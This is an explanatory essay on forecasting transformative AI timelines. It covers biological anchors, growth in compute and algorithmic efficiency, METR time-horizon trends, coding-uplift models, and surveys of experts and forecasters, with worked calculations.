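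A model that could write a scientific paper no expert could distinguish from a human's could presumably do the thinking the paper required. But a model could also be an excellent scientist without writing like a person, so *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a forum post explaining the method, treats the result as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long stretches.

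Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* points out that the bound relies on scaling laws holding far outside the range where researchers measured them. Small errors matter more as the gap approaches zero. The forecaster also has to choose how long a text the model must be able to produce, which has much the same effect as Cotra's choice of horizon. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* adds projections for algorithms and spending. In 2023, its default inputs, which extrapolated past trends, gave a median of 2036, though Epoch AI warned against taking the output as its authors' overall view.

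### A worked example and its growth rates

A forecaster who trusts neither method can still do this kind of calculation by spreading her probability over a wide range. Suppose that at the end of 2026 she is sure the threshold for transformative AI lies within 14 orders of magnitude above the current level of effective compute, and considers each order of magnitude equally likely. Her range runs roughly from today's largest models to the evolution anchor. The largest training run in Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

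If training computation grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude. Ten years of this growth would cover 11.8 of the 14 orders of magnitude, which gives an 84% chance of passing the threshold by the end of 2036. If effective compute grew by half as many orders of magnitude a year, the chance would be 42%.

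| Yearly growth in training computation | Yearly gain in efficiency | Orders of magnitude a year | Chance by end of 2036 | Chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 1.18 | 84% | Late 2032 |
| 2.2× | 1.7× | 0.59 | 42% | Late 2038 |
| 5× | 2× | 1.00 | 71% | End of 2033 |
| 5× | 10× | 1.70 | 100% | Early 2031 |

The 100% comes from her certainty about the range. Effective compute would pass the top of the range in 2035, and if transformative AI had still not arrived, the range would have been wrong. Widening the range to 20 orders of magnitude lowers the 84% to 59%.

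The fivefold growth in training computation agrees with the latest data. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the same rate for frontier language models since 2020. The 90% interval in Epoch AI's summary runs from fourfold to sixfold. Growth rates in that range would put the 84% between 77% and 90%.

The threefold gain in efficiency is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all between about three and four times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty. He includes improvements made after a model's main training, which most estimates largely miss. With his best guess, the forecast for the worked example would be the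 bottom row of the table.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the training needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Newer models can catch up through better data or *distillation*, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. The first developer to reach AGI would have no stronger model to learn from, so rates of catching up probably overstate progress at the frontier.

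The two kinds of growth may also depend on each other. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. As developers scale up, a single invention can therefore look like steady progress in algorithms. If growth in computation slows, measured gains in efficiency may slow with it, which makes the half-pace row more plausible than if the two were independent.

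There are good reasons to expect growth in training computation to slow. Part of the past growth came from training models for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year and will reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If nothing replaced this source of growth, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the chance by 2036 would fall from 84% to 74%. The leading companies' computing power has also grown faster than the world's supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects total chip production to constrain them more within a few years.

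Money is a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, while chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year. If costs keep rising that fast for ten more years, a run that now costs $1 billion would cost about $276 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Suppose spending instead stops growing at Cotra's limit, roughly $300 billion for the United States. It reaches that limit in 2031, and further gains have to come from cheaper chips and better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the chance by the end of 2036 is then about 64%. The 84% is therefore hard to defend as a forecast unless algorithms improve faster than that.

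### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 dialogue, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He didn't accept that the computation done by brains or evolution could show how much a machine would need. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, in ways that a steady rate of algorithmic improvement couldn't represent. This argument favours earlier dates, because if current methods would take until the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find one sooner.

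Averaging the anchors doesn't answer him. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a forum post from 2026, compares the method with rough estimates that multiply several guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five, because some errors cancel. This works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. The post treats an evolution anchor made up mostly of nematodes as a sign that Cotra's estimates had lost that connection. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman's main criticism of the draft in April 2020 was its "ecumenical" approach.

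In reply, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, notes that the extreme anchors largely cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. The weights in the table support this for the median, since removing every anchor except the three neural network ones leaves it at the medium horizon. The extreme anchors still affect the tails of the distribution, and therefore the 10% date.

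Cotra estimated that machines were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph raises a narrower objection that is harder to dismiss. He points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later. They are therefore weak evidence of how good algorithms were in 2020, the model's starting point for algorithmic improvements.

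Karnofsky grants many of the method's weaknesses. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI through one giant run of blind trial and error. He also agrees that it may be harder to give a model enough attempts at an important task than to pay for the computation. A climate model tries to include every major influence on temperature, and Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter. He uses it to decide which probabilities are defensible:

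| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

He sets the lower limit in 2060 because developers should by then be able to afford nearly any training run they could want, and will have had forty years to solve the other problems.

The lower limits have held up better than the upper limits. Karnofsky's 50% upper limit for 2036 relied partly on long-horizon training still being out of reach then. Starting from 10²⁶ operations in 2025, the long-horizon requirement of 10³⁷ is 28 years away at Cotra's growth rates but less than ten years away if computation grows fifteenfold a year. Faster growth therefore weakens the case for the upper limit and strengthens the case for the lower ones. Yudkowsky's point about undiscovered methods also counts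 only against the upper limits, because a better method can require less computation than any anchor. The lower limits could still be too high, because abundant computation might not be enough.

### Which inputs were wrong

Cotra's errors since 2020 were concentrated in one place. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked the forecasts against Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. She left out the growing length of training runs. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%, or a threefold gain. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth that the retrospective attributes to her forecast. (Her long-run rates imply the lower figure of 2.5, but she expected faster growth before 2025.)

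At 10.7-fold annual growth, going from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10³⁴ operations takes about eight years instead of 22. This moves the end date from 2047 to 2033 without any change to the anchors.

Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three years because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, which nobody could yet do with a transformative model. Without this adjustment, she would have estimated a gain of about 1.7 times a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the adjustment explains about a third of her error, and her choice of evidence explains the rest. Later work found that apparent progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones. Cotra had written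 that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major input.

She also used a single value for each key growth rate in the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this early on, because fixed values for important unknowns make the final distribution too narrow. In the model, timelines as short as the median Alexander considers current in 2026 had less than a 10% chance. A range for algorithmic progress as wide as Ho's would have given early dates much more weight.

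Crox also updated a 2023 model by Davidson, which extends Cotra's by letting AI speed up its own development. Davidson's model had put full automation of the economy around 2040, and the new growth rates alone move that date to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to estimate that the systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research. He admits that this figure is hard to support with data, and it lowers the computation needed by almost four orders of magnitude. Alexander attributes the whole change to the growth rates and is somewhat encouraged that the forecast needed so little repair. But the evidence since 2020 has tested only those rates. Nobody has yet observed how much computation AGI needs, and although many people in the field now also expect it around 2030, their agreement doesn't test the anchors. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*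 is more suspicious, arguing that any bureaucracy can find someone who will sincerely write a long technical report with a conclusion that doesn't shock it. If so, a better figure for algorithms might have been offset by changes elsewhere in the model, though nobody can check this.

### Reasoning models and inference

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both assume that more training computation makes a model more able. Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on two other ways to make models more able. One is reinforcement learning after the main training, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward successful attempts. The other is *inference-time compute*, the extra computation a finished model uses to work on a problem before it answers.

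These methods have weakened the link between the size of a training run and the capability of the resulting model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. It also reports that on some benchmarks reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the Transformer did. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The dashboard still gives a single rate of fivefold growth in training computation since 2020.

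*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this is the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander considers it too small to matter much when the gap to AGI spans many orders of magnitude. A commenter on the same post agrees with him, calling it a gain of about two years. The commenter says developers can't keep repeating it, because a model that thinks for long enough costs more than a person. But the cost of long thinking may be falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

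Whether the extra cost matters depends on the milestone. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁸ operations can do a certain job cheaply, and a model trained with 10²⁷ can do it by thinking a thousand times longer. The second model might meet a definition that ignores price but fail the LEAP panel's, which allows no more than five times the human cost. The training computation needed therefore depends on how much a user is willing to spend on each answer. A forecaster could count all three kinds of computation together, but Epoch AI notes that companies have published too little about post-training to estimate a reliable trend.

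## Extrapolating measured capabilities to a threshold

Because companies publish little about how they train their newest models, many forecasters start from measurements of what the models can do. They fit a trend to past results and extend it to the level they think a milestone requires. They can mismeasure the trend, so that the ability they care about grows faster or slower than predicted. They can also misjudge the threshold, so that models reach it on schedule but the milestone still doesn't arrive.

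### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, produces the series behind most of these forecasts. It collects software tasks that a computer can mark automatically and times skilled people on them, or estimates a time if it has no measurement. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time rises. The curve is easiest to read in odds:

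odds of success = (H ÷ t)^β

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. When t equals H, the odds of success are 1 to 1.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the 50% horizon is also 4 times the 80% horizon, so β is about 1. The same curve implies 95% success on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% on tasks of about ten minutes.

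Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of these systems. Under the formula, a stricter bar adds a fixed delay if β stays at 1, because horizons at every success rate then grow at the same pace. The 95% horizon is always a nineteenth of the 50% horizon, so it lags by 4.2 doublings, or 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months. If β falls, the lag grows.

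The estimated growth rate depends on the trend's start date. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every six months between the first two models and about every three and a half months between the last two. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

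The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then at more than three hours after enlarging its collection to 228 tasks. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people, and that many of the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that its tasks involve no other agents, rarely require conserving a scarce resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. The human times also leave out people who failed. Daniel Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, points out in *50*, an interview with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, that if one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task.

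If the human time for every task were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be unaffected. The forecaster could correct for this by doubling her threshold. If only the long tasks had inflated times, the trend would be too steep. This is a real concern because METR has had to guess the times for long tasks more often than for short ones.

### The top of the scale

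METR can measure a model well only if its tasks include some that the model usually fails, and few of them were that hard for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, those ends are more than 14 months of progress apart. METR's David Rein, whom Timothy Lee quotes, warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR's page for new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes figures above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. The 16 hours for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as a lower bound.

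Some forecasters get past the ceiling by using a broader index. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes the relation holds beyond the range in which anyone has checked it.

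METR itself responded by finding harder tasks. Its 20 November update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

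These results matter more for SAR, which requires AIs to do research without human colleagues, than for the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. A company could reach AC with AIs that write excellent software and have poor ideas about what to test, but it could hardly reach SAR with them. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so progress in coding is an unreliable guide to progress in research judgement.

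The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure with no pass mark, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The measure includes the cost of experiments and has no obvious ceiling, but results from one contest, where people had already optimised the training heavily, aren't enough to establish a trend.

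### From sixteen hours to ten work-years

Suppose a forecaster accepts a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 and wants to know when it will reach one work-month, or 167 hours. That is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away, and ten work-years are 10.3 doublings away. The first and fourth rows of the table show these numbers of doublings multiplied by a constant doubling time. In the other rows, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

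| First doubling | Each later doubling | Months to one work-month | Months to one work-year | Months to ten work-years | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Same length | 14 | 28 | 41 | Never |
| 4 months | 10% shorter | 12 | 21 | 26 | 40 |
| 4 months | 20% shorter | 11 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 7 months | Same length | 24 | 49 | 72 | Never |
| 7 months | 10% shorter | 21 | 36 | 46 | 70 |

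With steady growth, capabilities reach one work-month in May 2027 at the faster rate or March 2028 at the slower one, and ten work-years in August 2029 or March 2032. Raising the threshold tenfold adds 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. At a threshold of one work-year, choosing the wrong doubling time moves the date by 21 months.

In the accelerating rows, the doublings add up to a finite time. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, any number of doublings fits within 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1). Forecasters call such a curve *superexponential*. The choice of threshold affects the date much less on this curve, since going from one work-year to ten takes under six months, compared with 13 when every doubling takes four months. Much of the disagreement about dates is therefore about whether doubling times will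 shrink.

Lifland's main argument on AXRP is that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. If an AI can beat the best human at tasks of every length, its success rate never falls to 50%, so its horizon is infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. He also thinks that a worker who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. Planning and noticing mistakes help with every long task, so they have to be learned only once.

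The argument supports a bend at some point but gives little indication of when. Lifland admits that his belief in it hardly depends on past data, and he set its strength partly by judging how hard various jumps in task length would be. A weak bend makes almost no difference. If each doubling takes 1% less time than the last, the trend reaches tasks of ten work-years in 39 months instead of 41.

A single result is also poor evidence about the shape of the trend. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's finding that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A reader replied that this was strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, which showed four hours by the end of 2025. Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months later than the curve predicted. That doesn't show that the curve was right, because METR had changed its tasks in between and a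 fast exponential could also have reached four hours by then.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project's model, released with *AI 2027* in April 2025, put 45% weight on a superexponential trend, 45% on an exponential one and 10% on something slower. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". He objected that the superexponential version, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last, had little justification and fitted METR's past data badly. He also showed that the model's forecast barely depended on the starting horizon.

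The second row of the table shows why. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the curve reaches ten work-years in 26 months. Starting from one minute, almost a thousand times shorter, it takes 35 months. With steady four-month doublings, the same change in starting point would add 40 months. The curve gives nearly the same date for a system that can work for two days as for one that can work for a minute, so its forecast depends little on the measured horizon.

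The team accepted several of titotal's points and corrected the model, but they still thought the trend would accelerate for the conceptual reasons Lifland gives. Lifland has since said that they put much less work into that model than into its successor. Lifland and colleagues also report that his own median at the time for a milestone slightly stronger than AC was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

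titotal's criticism of the mathematics was right, and it applies to any model with this kind of curve. It doesn't show that progress won't accelerate. A forecaster who believes in acceleration can still use such a model, as long as she presents the date as mainly a consequence of that belief. Lifland now puts about 90% on some degree of superexponential growth, with a wide range for its strength, so the successor model depends on the assumption even more when he uses time horizons.

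### The AI Futures Model

The successor, the AI Futures Model, relates ability to effective compute instead of calendar time. This lets it represent a slowdown in investment or a speed-up from AI doing research. For example, if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the horizon doubles every four months, each doubling takes about 0.39 orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute then grows by half as many orders of magnitude a year, the doubling time becomes eight months, although the relation between compute and ability hasn't changed.

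The model first has to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. Since August 2026 it has had three ways of doing so:

- **Time horizon.** The forecaster chooses the horizon she thinks AC needs and how strongly the trend bends, and the model finds the effective compute at which the horizon gets there.
- **Revenue.** The model extends the past relation between ability and the leading AI developer's annual revenue to the revenue she expects that company to have at AC.
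- **Coding uplift.** She estimates how much AI speeds up programming today and how fast that is changing, and the model works out when AIs alone would be worth more than the engineers alone.

Lifland and colleagues prefer uplift. They say that people disagree widely about how sharply the horizon trend bends, and that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC. Revenue is easy to measure but only loosely connected to coding. It has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading company earns $60 billion a year and would earn $1 trillion at AC. The index would then have to rise 18 more points, which would take 15 months at 15 points a year. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers, and the $1 trillion is a guess.

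In the uplift method, the model combines human programmers and AI agents into a single quantity of coding labour. It assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute increases. Today's uplift sets one point on that curve, and the uplift's growth rate sets how quickly AI becomes able to do the remaining tasks. The model therefore calculates the uplift at AC, rather than the forecaster choosing it, and the median result is 32.

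The group also offers a much simpler rule, in which (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so (uplift − 1) is the extra output that comes from AI. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC and a doubling time of five months. On those estimates, the extra output must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

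| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months to AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 4 today | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is 1.2 today | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 6 | 12 | August 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

The uplift of 6 comes from the hypothetical software company described earlier, which reached AC at that level because its engineers and AIs complemented each other so well. The uplift that corresponds to AC is therefore less certain than it first looks. It is still easier to reason about than a horizon, because AC is defined in terms of how much AI and engineers contribute.

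The full model gives Kokotajlo an earlier date than the simple rule, partly because it includes AI speeding up AI research. His August median was November 2027. In the same update, the group corrected an omission that had made very fast progress after AC look too likely. The model had left out the fact that a company must train a new AI model with a better algorithm before benefiting from it.

### Measuring coding uplift

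Uplift is harder to measure than a horizon, and people's own estimates of it are unreliable. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't suggest people have become better at judging the effect. In a later assessment of Anthropic, METR called the staff's reports of dramatic uplift "challenging to interpret" (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

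Surveys of Anthropic's staff showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra output rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase with a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, which arrived near the end of that period, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They argue that exaggeration affects the doubling time only if it has grown. This holds if staff overstate the extra output by a constant factor. If the true extra output is always a third of what they report, today's uplift is 2 instead of 4, which delays AC by 1.6 doublings. But enthusiasm for AI inside these companies may well have grown along with its use, in which case the doubling time would be wrong too.

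Experiments also have problems. A later METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took. On 30 November, in *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, METR described a pilot that avoids some of these difficulties. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Nobody had to work without AI, so the design measures how much more one model helps than another.

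Another way to estimate how much AI raises researchers' output is to start from the amount of code they produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model in which coding and other work each account for half of a researcher's output, and AI speeds up only coding, an eightfold increase in code multiplies total output by the square root of 8, or 2.8. If AI-written code needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the figure falls to 2.1. It falls further if researchers now write code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing.

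Even a 2.8-times speedup in labour would speed up AI progress by less than that, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. People use "uplift" for the speedup of programming, of a researcher's whole job and of AI progress, and a forecaster who puts one of these into a formula meant for another can easily move the forecast date of AC by a year.

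OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, 60 people with agents are worth 100 without, an uplift of about 1.7. Asking people what they would give up may limit exaggeration, but the trade was hypothetical.

### Naam's evidence from OpenAI and Google

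On real research tasks inside the companies, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google (roughly six hours) and 33 times as long for OpenAI (roughly nine hours). He calculates that the figure in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

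Part of this gap was expected. METR's human times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. *AI 2027* was written with this difference in mind and states its forecasts in METR's units. If the factor of ten applies in full, the remaining gaps are factors of about 4 and 3, or roughly two doublings each.

A constant gap would be a problem with the threshold. If the forecaster had assumed that benchmark hours were real hours, a factor of 33 delays her forecast by five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time. If she chose ten work-years on the benchmark because she expected real work to be harder, she has already allowed for the gap. Her threshold divided by 33 is about 600 hours of real work, or less than four months.

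Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, which would mean that the benchmark overstates the trend. OpenAI's figures make it possible to check this roughly. Taking the middle of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and applying the logistic formula gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
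| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The last row is the least certain, because it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. It agrees with Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since he adjusted his figure and this one is unadjusted. Still, the table suggests he is right about reliable performance, which barely improved. The best evidence against his view is also in the table, where the 50% success horizon on OpenAI's own work doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark's pace. Real progress may have been even faster, because researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

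Both results follow from the fall in β. Success rates now decline more gently as tasks get longer, so agents have improved more on long tasks than on short ones. Lifland predicted on AXRP that the curve would flatten like this as AIs became better at sustained work, though he thought the flattening might not have begun. It therefore somewhat supports his view that horizons will grow faster and faster. It also means that agents still fail too many short tasks, for reasons that have little to do with length. In OpenAI's data, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

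How much these failures matter depends on how easily people notice them. If an agent's program crashes, an engineer can run the agent again, so a 50% success rate may be good enough. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. For work like that, the 80% horizon is closer to what a company needs, and even 80% may be too low.

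The choice changes the forecast by more than a decade. If a company could do without its engineers once agents succeeded half the time on real tasks that take a work-month, the five-month trend would reach that point in about 31 months, in mid-2029. If the company needed 80% success and the 19-month trend continued, the wait would be more than 14 years. Seven months of data can't support a forecast that long, and one improvement in reliability could greatly shorten the wait. But faster progress on the benchmark would not shorten it by itself, because METR's tasks leave out much of what makes agents fail at OpenAI.

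## Collecting the judgement of experts, forecasters and markets

Measurements of AI can't show whether a company could do without its engineers once its agents succeed half the time, so somebody has to judge that. A forecaster can ask AI researchers, ask people with good forecasting records, or look at prices in markets where traders lose money if they are wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of experts and found that every group had moved its estimates earlier in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

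### The latest answers

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected the answers to the fourth in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The LEAP dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Metaculus dates for July 2026 come from its own question list, and the one for 2022 comes from Epoch AI.

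| Source | Milestone | Collected | Sample | Date of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Machines outperform people at every task | 2022 | 738 researchers | 2059 |
| AI Impacts | Machines outperform people at every task | October 2023 | 1,714 of 2,778 researchers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of occupations | October 2023 | 774 of 2,778 researchers | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | Machines outperform people at every task | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | 2042 |
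| AI Impacts | Full automation of occupations | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in the whole survey | 2098 |
| LEAP | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April to May 2026 | The panel's AI experts | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | April to May 2026 | The panel's superforecasters | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus | AGI | October 2022 | 314 forecasters | 2039 |
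| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | October 2032 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | August 2028 |

On the same condition, the LEAP experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% they give to the condition turns these into 20% and 60%, so their unconditional median is around 2057. (This treats the group's medians as one person's opinions, which is only roughly right.)

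The column of collection dates matters because people keep citing old figures. In November 2026 the news site ViveUSA still presented 2047 as the researchers' prediction, although a later survey in the same series had put it at 2042, and that estimate was itself almost two years old.

AI Impacts also recruits new respondents each time, so some of the change between its surveys could come from different people answering. LEAP avoids this by returning to the same panel. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, though about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

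### Asking for a year or for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI Impacts turned answers to its 2023 survey into dates. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the *fixed-probabilities* form). The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years* form).

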